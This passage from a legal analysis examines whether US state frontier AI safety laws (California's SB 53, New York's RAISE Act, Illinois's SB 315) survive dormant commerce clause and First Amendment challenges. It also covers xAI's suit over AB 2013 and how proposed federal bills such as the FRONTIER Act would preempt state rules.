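It is uncertain how much the letter mattered, since more than 80 percent of state AI bills fail anyway, according to EPIC. But Utah's Republican leaders had good reason to avoid a public fight with a Republican president, and calling the bill "unfixable" left its sponsor no amendment to offer. A legislature can also drop a bill quietly, but it has to vote to repeal a law. Pressure is therefore likely to work best before a bill passes, in states that the president's party controls.

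The order's power to discourage state AI laws has limits. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the 2025 moratorium, and days after the order, Florida's Ron DeSantis still wanted his state to go ahead with AI legislation. State legislators introduced around 1,400 AI bills in the first half of 2026, compared with about 1,200 in all of 2025, according to figures EPIC cites. Those totals include many minor bills, but they do not suggest that the order deterred legislatures from taking up AI.

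The order did not stop New York or Illinois either. Both completed their frontier laws in 2026 while facing a possible loss of broadband money and a federal lawsuit, and Illinois went further than California had. New York weakened its original bill, but only to match a California law that the White House also wanted to displace.

Pressure on states has achieved more than legal action, but mainly where state leaders were Republican or already had doubts. The administration can point to a rewritten law in Colorado and a failed bill in Utah, but it has no court decision displacing a state AI law.

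A federal lawsuit might still delay a frontier law even if it fails. California eventually won the litigation over its 2018 net neutrality law, but it did not enforce the law until 2021 because it had agreed to wait for the courts. If the Justice Department sued Illinois in 2027 and the state made a similar agreement, developers could miss the first yearly audits, due in 2028, even if a judge later upheld the entire act.

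## Whether the state laws violate the Constitution without any federal statute

Without a federal AI statute, anyone who challenges SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 has to argue that the law violates the Constitution. Challengers have two serious arguments. One is that regulating a product sold everywhere burdens interstate trade, which the dormant commerce clause limits states' power to do. The other is that forcing a company to publish safety documents violates its freedom of speech. The commerce argument is closer to the industry's complaint about a patchwork of laws, but the speech argument is the greater threat to the frontier laws.

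### Three tests for burdens on interstate trade

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not legislated, because otherwise each state could shut out its neighbors' goods. Congress can authorize state laws that would otherwise violate this limit.

A court first asks whether the law discriminates against other states' businesses. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that let in-state wineries ship wine directly to customers but barred or hindered direct shipments from out-of-state wineries. A discriminatory law survives only if the state has a legitimate purpose that it can't achieve without discriminating. Maine met that standard in 1986, when it defended a ban on imported baitfish by showing that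 the fish carried parasites and that nobody had a reliable way to inspect them.

The next test is whether a state law controls business wholly outside the state. Beer once cost more in Connecticut than in neighboring states, so residents drove across the border to buy it. Connecticut responded by requiring brewers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. A brewer therefore had to consider Connecticut law before changing a price in Massachusetts. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down the law because in practice it controlled prices in the other states. The law also discriminated, since it burdened only brewers that sold across state lines.

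A law that passes both tests can still fail Pike balancing, under which a neutral law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Bruce Church grew cantaloupes in Arizona and trucked them 31 miles to its packing plant in California. Arizona ordered the company to pack the melons in the state so that Arizona growers would get the credit for good fruit. Complying would have required a new plant costing about $200,000. The Court accepted that Arizona had a legitimate interest in its growers' reputation but thought it far too slight to justify the expense.

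### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork, wherever it was produced, from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports most of its pork, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers in other states. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states, and that this law failed Pike balancing in any case.

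All nine justices rejected the first argument. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, explained that cases like *Healy* had involved laws designed to deprive other states' businesses and consumers of a competitive advantage. Many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere, so the producers' rule would have endangered much legislation that nobody had thought unconstitutional.

The justices split badly on balancing. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) sets out their positions:

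| Justices | Can judges weigh costs against benefits in a case like this? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the law |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Uphold the law |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Uphold the law |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for balancing |

Six justices accepted balancing and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden, but the producers lost because only four justices held both views. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought a judge could not compare farmers' money with Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Gorsuch likened the task to deciding "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy", a line from Justice Scalia that legal journalist Amy Howe quoted in her report on the decision.

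The majority's reasoning is fairly narrow. Five justices agreed that no special rule forbids laws with effects outside the state, that Pike mostly serves to expose hidden discrimination, and that judges should use "extreme caution" before striking down a neutral law. The Congressional Research Service concluded that future challengers would have to allege discrimination before a court would balance a law's burdens and benefits. That probably goes too far, since six justices were willing to do this balancing in at least some cases without discrimination.

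The separate opinions give challengers some arguments. Chief Justice Roberts suggested that sweeping effects outside a state could count as part of the burden under Pike. Justice Kavanaugh stressed that farmers could not afford to lose a market as large as California, and suggested that challengers might use other parts of the Constitution, such as the clause requiring states to respect one another's laws. Justice Barrett objected to weighing benefits against burdens of a different kind, so she might apply the balancing test where both were economic.

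The Court also left open how to treat state laws that conflict with one another. In 1959, it struck down an Illinois rule that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a trucker driving between the two states had to stop and change the equipment.

### Later decisions by appeals courts

Courts have mostly upheld neutral state laws since 2023. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected another pork group's challenge to the California law in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld Massachusetts's similar pork law that same year. Even critics of state regulation acknowledge the trend. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) describes "a significant retreat" by the courts and asks Congress and the executive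 branch to act instead.

Challengers won an important case in 2025, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*. Minnesota had barred manufacturers from excessively raising the price of generic drugs that ended up with Minnesota patients. Many manufacturers sold to wholesalers in other states and had no part in the later sale in Minnesota. The appeals court in St. Louis kept the law blocked because it controlled prices in sales made entirely outside the state. *Healy* therefore still matters when a state regulates the terms of a transaction outside its borders, but a state can usually set conditions on products sold within them.

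### How the frontier laws would fare

The frontier laws easily pass the discrimination test. They apply to companies based on computing power and revenue, and California's SB 53 falls most heavily on California's own industry. New York and Illinois have few large developers, so most of the companies they regulate are from elsewhere, but that isn't enough to show discrimination. In 1978, the Supreme Court let Maryland bar oil producers from running gas stations even though every oil producer was based outside Maryland. A state law would be much more likely to fail the test if it required developers to hire local auditors.

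Control of conduct outside the state is a closer question, and SB 53 is the most vulnerable of the three laws because it does not require the developer or model to have a connection to California. The pork law applied only to meat sold in California, while SB 53's text could cover a company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it to a Californian. The majority in the pork case distinguished an older case about an Illinois law that regulated company takeovers even when no shareholder lived in Illinois, but it did not endorse laws of that kind. New York avoided most of the problem by requiring a link to the state.

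SB 53's missing limit is unlikely to get the law struck down. The large American developers either have offices in California or sell there, so none is well placed to sue over it. If a company without those ties did sue, a judge could exempt that company and leave the law in force for everyone else. California courts also presume that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless it made that clear.

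The duty concerning internal use reaches furthest into conduct outside the state. A developer must tell California and New York about its assessments of the risks from models that its own staff use before release, perhaps in a data center in another state. An incident report can also concern an event elsewhere, such as a loss of control in a Texas data center. But in both cases the state requires only information. It does not tell the developer how to run its data center, whereas Minnesota told drug makers how much they could charge.

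On Pike balancing, the cost differs from duty to duty:

- The framework and transparency reports cost relatively little, because one set will do for all three states.
- Incident reports cost little to send. The burden is mainly that engineers dealing with an emergency have to stop and explain it to several state offices.
- Ownership statements are cheap too, but their benefit is harder to explain, since knowing who owns 5 percent of a company does little to prevent a cyberattack. A developer without a current statement may not operate in New York or Illinois, so a missed filing could have consequences out of proportion to its purpose.
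- Audits are probably the most expensive duty. They also have a clear purpose, because without them nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it follows its plan.
- Whistleblower protection is ordinary employment law, at least for people who work in the state.

None of these burdens looks close to "clearly excessive" for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's abandoned ban on unreasonably risky deployment would have been a harder case, because it could have kept a finished product out of a large market.

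### One model for every state

The challengers' best argument is that a frontier model is harder to divide by state than pork. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens and send only their meat to California, but a developer serves one model to everybody. If California makes the developer change how it tests or secures the model, the product changes in Ohio too. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* similarly argues that AI affects interstate commerce far more than the products of the agrarian and industrial ages did. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that the doctrine is "far from dormant" despite the pork decision.

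Supporters of state power could reply that companies can often tell which state a customer is in. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether services can do this reliably, and finds support for that view in the pork case. A developer could use location data to withhold a chatbot from New York. But location data helps little with rules about how a company trains or secures a model, because the company does this once for all its customers. SB 53 also does not depend on sales in California, so a developer that withdrew from the state might still have to comply.

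The better reply is that the frontier laws do not require any particular model design, because they let developers choose their own safeguards. A developer that changes its safeguards for Ohio does so mostly because it made a promise about its whole operation, which it can revise. An incident report sent to Sacramento does not change what an Ohio customer buys. This reply would be much weaker against a state that set its own safety standard for models, such as a minimum score on a test of resistance to misuse. Two states could then demand incompatible designs, as Illinois and Arkansas did with truck mudguards.

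If the same nine justices heard a case against SB 53, the challengers would probably need Sotomayor or Kagan. Both accept balancing, but neither thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden, even though some farmers would have had to rebuild their barns. Barrett was more receptive to the burden argument, but to rule for the challengers she would have to weigh compliance costs against preventing mass deaths, which is at least as hard as weighing them against preventing cruelty to pigs.

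### The evidence a court would want

*Pike* cases depend on facts. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), Iowa defended a ban on 65-foot double trailers as a safety measure. The state lost after evidence at a 14-day trial showed that the longer trucks were about as safe as the ones Iowa allowed, and that the ban forced trucking companies to use smaller trucks or drive around the state.

A developer suing Illinois would have to produce similar evidence about audits, such as what the auditor charged, how many staff hours the audit took and whether it delayed a release. A judge would want to know how much of the expense and delay came from Illinois law and how much the company would have incurred anyway through its own safety work or to comply with California's law. Broad forecasts about innovation would not help much. When xAI asked a court to block a different California law, the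 judge criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

The states would have to show a local benefit. A cyberattack on the power grid or an engineered epidemic would hurt Californians as much as anyone, and states have always protected public health and safety. But no audit has taken place, and no state has published an incident summary. Challengers would argue that the benefit is speculative and mostly national. Pike requires only a "putative" benefit, however, so a state does not have to wait for a catastrophe to show one. Incident summaries published from 2027 onward could support either side.

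The American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat*, written after the pork decision, noted that no court had struck down a state clean-energy law under *Pike* alone. Those laws affect regional power markets and cost far more than a safety report.

### Whether the federal government can sue

A developer can bring a commerce clause claim under the federal civil rights statute that allows suits against state officials, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that businesses may do so. The Justice Department cannot use that statute, which protects people and companies from states. It also cannot join a commerce clause suit the way it joined xAI's lawsuit in Colorado, because the provision it used there is limited to equal protection.

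The Justice Department has an old precedent for suing on its own. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court let the federal government obtain an order against the leaders of a railroad strike that was obstructing interstate commerce and the mail. The department evidently thinks it can use this kind of power against states. In May 2025, it sued New York and Vermont over laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage, claiming, among other things, that the laws violate the commerce clause. A state would answer that the clause gives power to Congress, so the president should not be able to use it to win in court what Congress has refused him. A judge might sympathize, but Congress does not authorize states to burden commerce just by refusing to preempt their laws.

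Even if a court let the department sue, it would apply the same tests, and most of the evidence about burden would have to come from developers. Some would be reluctant to testify because they supported the laws or have already complied with them. In Colorado, the department left the commerce clause claim to xAI, and its own complaint did not mention effects on other states, as Cooper and colleagues pointed out.

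### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have this right too. Courts judge a law that compels speech by one of three standards, described in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). Strict scrutiny, the most demanding, requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and states usually lose. Intermediate scrutiny, the next most demanding, applies to commercial speech and comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by an electric company. It requires the state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

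The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, because an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts that customers need. A required disclosure passes this test if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", is reasonably related to the state's interest and does not impose an undue burden. The legal case for nutrition labels and cigarette warnings depends on similar reasoning.

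The Supreme Court made *Zauderer* harder to use in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*'s lenient standard because the notice described services the clinics did not provide and because abortion is controversial. It said it was not questioning traditional health and safety warnings.

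Appeals courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley rule requiring warnings about cell phone radiation. It later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and about the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Some experts think the catastrophic risks of AI are exaggerated, so a developer could make a similar argument.

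*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the precedent that should worry the states most. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and ordered a lower court to block that requirement. It thought California could probably make a company publish its existing policies, but not its opinions on contested topics the state had chosen. California later settled and agreed not to enforce that part of the law. The same court blocked another requirement, that online services assess and report the risks their products pose to children, because complying meant giving opinions about harmful content.

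### xAI's suit over training data

The first major test for AI transparency laws concerns California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which is separate from SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources or owners, its rough size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information.

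xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow. A day later it published the safety framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted AB 2013 summaries without suing, Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that January.

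Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, for example by whether they were trained on medical data. He was inclined to see the required facts as uncontroversial but still applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" but not a likelihood of eventually winning, and he wanted more evidence about whether consumers would use the summaries.

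xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The company wants strict scrutiny. Its supporters in the case have to overcome opposition from some free-speech advocates: the Knight Institute at Columbia University, which defends the First Amendment, filed a brief asking for a relaxed standard for this type of law (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes it).

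In another brief, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups compare the summaries to an ingredient label. They answer xAI's complaint that it has no commercial reason to publish the summaries by arguing that a food company has no commercial reason to advertise saturated fat either, and that disclosure laws are meant to provide information sellers would rather keep quiet.

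xAI set out its broader theory in a Supreme Court case about drug prices. Oregon requires drug makers to explain certain price increases, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that requirement in 2025 under intermediate scrutiny. One judge, Carlos Bea, dissented because he thought the explanations were not commercial speech, according to PhRMA's *Petition Appendix* (2026). In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), the company argued that the ruling has no limit. If a state can demand any information that interests consumers, it could make Rolex explain how it chooses who may buy a scarce watch. The brief would confine *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertisements, although a footnote accepts that health and safety warnings may qualify too.

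The Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on the Oregon case on 22 June, before deciding whether to hear it. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, reads the request as a sign of the justices' interest. The administration's reply involves a difficult choice, because a broad ruling for the drug makers would help it challenge state AI laws but would also endanger federal disclosure rules, such as those for investors.

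### What the case could mean for the frontier laws

A loss for California would not automatically invalidate SB 53. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for xAI while the lawsuit continues, and a ruling based on vagueness or trade secrets would have little effect on other laws. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj calls a safety valve. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling could threaten all three frontier laws if it applied strict scrutiny whenever a state makes a company publish information outside its advertising, although opponents of the suit think xAI will probably lose. Such a ruling would bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, which are under different appeals courts.

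A win for California in the AB 2013 case would not fully protect the frontier laws. Judge Bernal found that AB 2013's summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose a product. A frontier AI framework mainly protects bystanders. Someone choosing a model to write software has little reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen, so a judge might not treat the framework as commercial speech and might apply strict scrutiny. A state would have some chance of meeting even that standard, because preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest than informing shoppers. But it would still have to explain why the public needs to see the documents when developers could send them to officials in confidence.

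Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid imposing the government's view of a disputed issue. Applied to the frontier laws, that advice gives roughly this order, from the safest duty to the most exposed:

| Duty | What the developer has to say | Main weakness under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What happened, told to officials in confidence | Almost none, except where the developer must judge whether deception raised catastrophic risk |
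| Ownership statements | Who owns the company | Very little, because these are plain facts |
| Basic transparency reports | Release date, intended uses and restrictions | Similar to AB 2013, so they depend on the same appeal |
| Confidential summaries of internal-use risk | The developer's own judgment, told to officials | They require opinions, but not public ones |
| Published audit reports | An auditor's findings | The developer has to publish someone else's criticism |
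| Frontier AI framework | The developer's policy on topics the state chose | A court could see it as an existing policy or as forced opinion |
| Published summaries of risk assessments | How dangerous the developer thinks its model is | Closest to the reports on children's risks that the Ninth Circuit blocked |

Whistleblower protection isn't on the list because it regulates how a company treats its employees. Incident reporting is the safest of the disclosure duties, partly because xAI itself distinguishes reporting to the government from disclosure to the public. That distinction isn't absolute, since states will publish anonymized summaries of the incidents, but the states write those summaries themselves.

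The frontier AI framework is the hardest to classify. California can argue that it only asks a developer to publish the policy it already follows, which *X Corp.* suggests is allowed. The developer can also write that it considers a risk remote, so the law doesn't force it to call its product dangerous. But the developer must address the catastrophic risks defined in the statute, in a document whose contents the statute prescribes, and a developer that had no such policy must write one.

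Published risk assessments have no comparable defense, because summarizing an assessment requires a developer to give an opinion. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law requiring large companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change, but left in force a companion law requiring them to publish emissions figures. The order gave no reasons and was not a final ruling, but it is consistent with the distinction between judgments and facts. If a court blocked the frontier laws' public risk summaries, California could ask developers to send them to state officials in confidence, as they already do with summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

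## What each federal bill would take from the states

A federal statute would make most of these constitutional arguments unnecessary. Judges would then have to decide which state laws its preemption clause covers, and the wording proposed since 2025 varies widely. The proposals range from one that would have displaced nearly every state rule written for AI to one that would leave stronger state rules in place. One clause is so ambiguous that SB 53 might survive it intact.

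### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 had the widest reach. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It would have placed no federal obligations on developers in exchange. No state had a frontier law yet, but the moratorium would have covered SB 53, which California enacted four months later. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and generally applicable laws that treated AI like other products. It also exempted any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty, so California could have prosecuted a company for hiding an incident but could not have sought a civil fine.

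The proposal failed in the Senate because of a dispute over its exceptions. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted such laws and child safety laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said almost any law might fail that condition. Blackburn abandoned the deal and moved to delete the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* (2025), by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the rejected text as a five-year pause, while Broadband Breakfast calls it a ten-year one.

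Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision after he lost Blackburn's support. That November, Trump urged Congress to try again through the annual defense bill, but it declined.

### Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Blackburn released her own bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* (U.S. Senate), whose full title forms the acronym TRUMP AMERICA AI. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Blackburn, 2026), she promised "one rulebook" for AI and complained that a patchwork of state laws had hindered innovation.

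The section headed "Preemption" only protects generally applicable law, including common law and sector-specific rules, from the rest of the bill. It does not itself displace any state law. SB 53 singles out frontier developers, so it is not generally applicable and the section does not protect it, but an opponent would still need another ground for displacing it. The titles on children's online safety and AI product liability have their own provisions on state law, and a developer could also argue that SB 53 conflicts with the bill's evaluation program for advanced AI.

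The federal duties are the most varied in any of the proposals:

- Chatbot developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, following minimum safeguards set by the FTC. State attorneys general could sue to enforce this duty.
- Public companies would report every quarter how many jobs they had cut, left unfilled or created because of AI.
- Training a model on copyrighted work without permission would no longer count as fair use.
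- The bill would repeal Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

Much of this has little to do with catastrophic risk. It would also cost AI companies far more than SB 53 does, so developers seeking relief from state safety laws would have little reason to accept this bargain.

### The Great American AI Act

The June 2026 draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". As Bullock points out, no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no close precedent for how far it reaches.

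The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it met the safety thresholds for release. Deployment meant making the model available to someone outside the company. State rules on safety frameworks and audits mostly concern the period before release, so the draft would almost certainly have preempted them.

It is less clear whether the draft would preempt incident reporting. Suppose someone stole the weights of a model released six months earlier and people were hurt as a result. New York could argue that its reporting duty concerned events after deployment, which the draft exempted. If the thief took a model the company was still testing or using only internally, that argument would fail. The state would then hear about thefts of released models but not of unreleased ones, which are often more capable. A court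 might avoid this result by treating the entire reporting duty as regulation of development, but the definition does not clearly support that.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the bar on state law would have ended after three years. The federal audit requirement would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed it, as would the section establishing CAISI. Illinois could then have revived its own audit rule, but developers elsewhere might have had no auditor.

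### What the FRONTIER Act added

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shortened the incident deadline, created a power to stop a dangerous model, and dropped the June draft's whistleblower section.

| | State frontier laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | More than $500 million in revenue last year | The same | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
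| Incident deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Report of stolen weights when nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Audit of compliance | Yearly, in Illinois only | Twice a year | Yearly |
| Outside judgment of whether safeguards are adequate | No | Twice a year | At least twice a year, for the very largest developers |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | For reports of violations of federal AI law | No |
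| Official who can suspend a dangerous model | None | None | Secretary of Commerce |

The spending test, like New York's original bill, would cover a heavily funded laboratory with few sales. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. It would judge whether the expected benefits of their models outweighed the catastrophic risk, a standard that no state law sets.

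The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

The new procedure would also become the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration wanted to repeat June's use of export controls against Anthropic on that ground, it would have to follow that procedure. Developers would gain a hearing and a right to go to court, which they may value as much as relief from state paperwork.

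### What "new" means in section 9

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage that risk, or incident reports to government. The bill does not define "new", which has at least three plausible readings.

**Later obligations.** A new obligation could be one that a state imposes after the federal act becomes law. On that reading, California could keep enforcing SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, but could not add to it. Illinois's audit rule would be a harder case because the state enacted it in July 2026, but no developer has to hire an auditor until 2028. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, a developer could argue that the obligation was still new. Regulations that New York's AI office issued after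 the act became law would be easier to challenge.

**Additional obligations.** A new obligation could instead mean one that federal law does not already impose. States could then keep the duties that match federal ones and lose only those that federal law lacks. Much of SB 53 would remain in force, since the federal duties on frameworks closely follow it. But the state laws require a framework to explain how the developer manages the risks of using its models internally. The FRONTIER Act's list has no separate item on that, so this requirement might be preempted.

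**Any special obligation.** A new obligation could also be any obligation that developers would not have under ordinary law. The bill would then preempt all the disclosure, audit and reporting duties in the three state frontier laws, regardless of when the states enacted them.

The best evidence for this last reading is the sponsors' official summary of the bill, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill's similarity to state law also supports this reading. The federal audit rule follows Illinois's almost point by point, including the ban on tying payment to the result and the 30-day deadline for publishing the report. The bill also copies the ownership filings. Congress would have less reason to copy state duties in such detail if it expected them to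 stay in force.

But Congress votes on the bill, not on a summary from a member's office. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court looked for preemption in a statute's text and structure and refused to infer it from the preferences of federal officials. Judges also try to give every word a purpose, and the sponsors could have left out "new" if they wanted to displace all state obligations in the three subjects. The summary also uses the word but doesn't explain it.

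Defenders of the state laws might also point to "adopt or enforce," but the phrase does not settle whether the clause spares existing laws. Forbidding enforcement may seem odd if it does, but a state could still pass a forbidden law in 2028, and Congress would want to stop the state from enforcing it.

States used to get some help from a presumption that Congress does not lightly displace their laws. The Supreme Court said in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that it would not apply the presumption where a statute has an express preemption clause, although lower courts have not always treated that as settling the question. A judge would therefore probably focus on the ordinary meaning of "new", which favors the existing laws, and on the overall bargain, which favors the developers. The outcome looks close to even, so a developer could not safely stop complying with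 SB 53 until a court had ruled.

Congress could settle the matter by specifying "whether enacted before or after this Act" or by listing the state laws it wanted to preserve. It should also define "substantive", because a state such as New York might require a copy of each federal incident report and argue that emailing one is not a substantive obligation.

### State duties with no federal replacement

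Section 9 largely limits preemption to the subjects the federal act regulates, as the sponsors say, but it protects more companies than the act regulates. The federal duties apply to frontier developers, whereas section 9 protects anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, except a company that only deploys one.

A small company might train a biological design model with a tenth of the computing power needed to count as a frontier model. The model could still help somebody make a dangerous virus. Section 9 would probably block a state law requiring the company to report the theft of the model's weights, because the incident-reporting subject covers security incidents involving any "AI model". The company would not have to report the theft to the federal government either. The bill lets the new Commerce Department official raise the computing threshold, which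 would exempt more models, but not lower it to cover this one.

Section 9 may leave states more room to require safety plans and audits from small developers. Its limits on those requirements depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model. A state could argue that the danger from a smaller model falls outside the definition, even if the model could kill many people. The argument is reasonable, but it would have an odd result, because California could require the small biology company to publish a safety plan but not to report a theft.

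The incident clause could preempt state laws well outside frontier AI. Read literally, it might cover a new state rule requiring self-driving car companies to report collisions, because those companies train AI models and a collision is a safety incident. The heading "Frontier AI incident reporting" gives a judge a good reason to reject that reading, but putting the limit in the definition would be safer.

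The size tests also differ, so a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years is large under state law but not under the FRONTIER Act. If section 9 displaced the state frontier laws, this company would no longer need a safety framework or an audit. It would still have to publish basic reports on its models and report incidents.

The bill's timing creates a temporary gap in the rules even for the largest companies. Their framework and audit duties would start a year after enactment, and the department would have up to 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. Section 9 includes no such delay. If it displaced SB 53 immediately, a developer could weaken its safety framework during that year without publishing a reason.

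### The November revision and two other proposals

Trahan's November revision would turn section 9 into a floor, but she had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Her summary leaves unclear what would happen to state laws exactly as protective as the federal one, which matters because the July bill copied so much from state laws.

A state can set a minimum wage equal to the federal one, since an employer can satisfy both with the same payment. New York could keep a 72-hour deadline identical to the federal one if Trahan's text followed that model, but not if the text preserved only stricter state laws. California's 15-day deadline would be preempted either way because it is weaker than the federal one.

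If "new" meant "later", the July bill would preserve SB 53 but stop California from strengthening it. A floor that saved only stricter laws might displace much of SB 53 but let California replace it with something tougher. The floor could therefore displace more of today's laws than the July bill would, but people who regard those laws as a first step would gain more from it.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promised a floor, but their November outline contains no operative clause for a court to interpret. The sponsors would have to decide the same question about equal laws.

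Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico published on 16 October while the company was circulating it confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would override some state laws and require outside evaluations, but evaluators would not need a license. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first and defend the decision afterward. Safety advocates objected to the preemption language. Anthropic agreed that the language was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, so the published wording does not reliably show which state duties the company wants to keep.

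### How courts read preemption clauses

Short phrases have decided major preemption cases. The Airline Deregulation Act bars state laws "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. In the late 1980s, state attorneys general tried to use consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. The Supreme Court stopped them in *Morales v. TWA* (1992) because rules about how airlines advertise fares have a connection with fares. The Court applied the bar even though the states had written those laws for every kind of business.

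The June draft would have avoided that result by covering only laws "specifically regulating" development. The FRONTIER Act would avoid it with a savings clause for generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Under either proposal, a state could still sue a developer for fraud if it lied about its safety testing. Without this language, a judge following *Morales* might treat the fraud case as a rule about safety disclosures.

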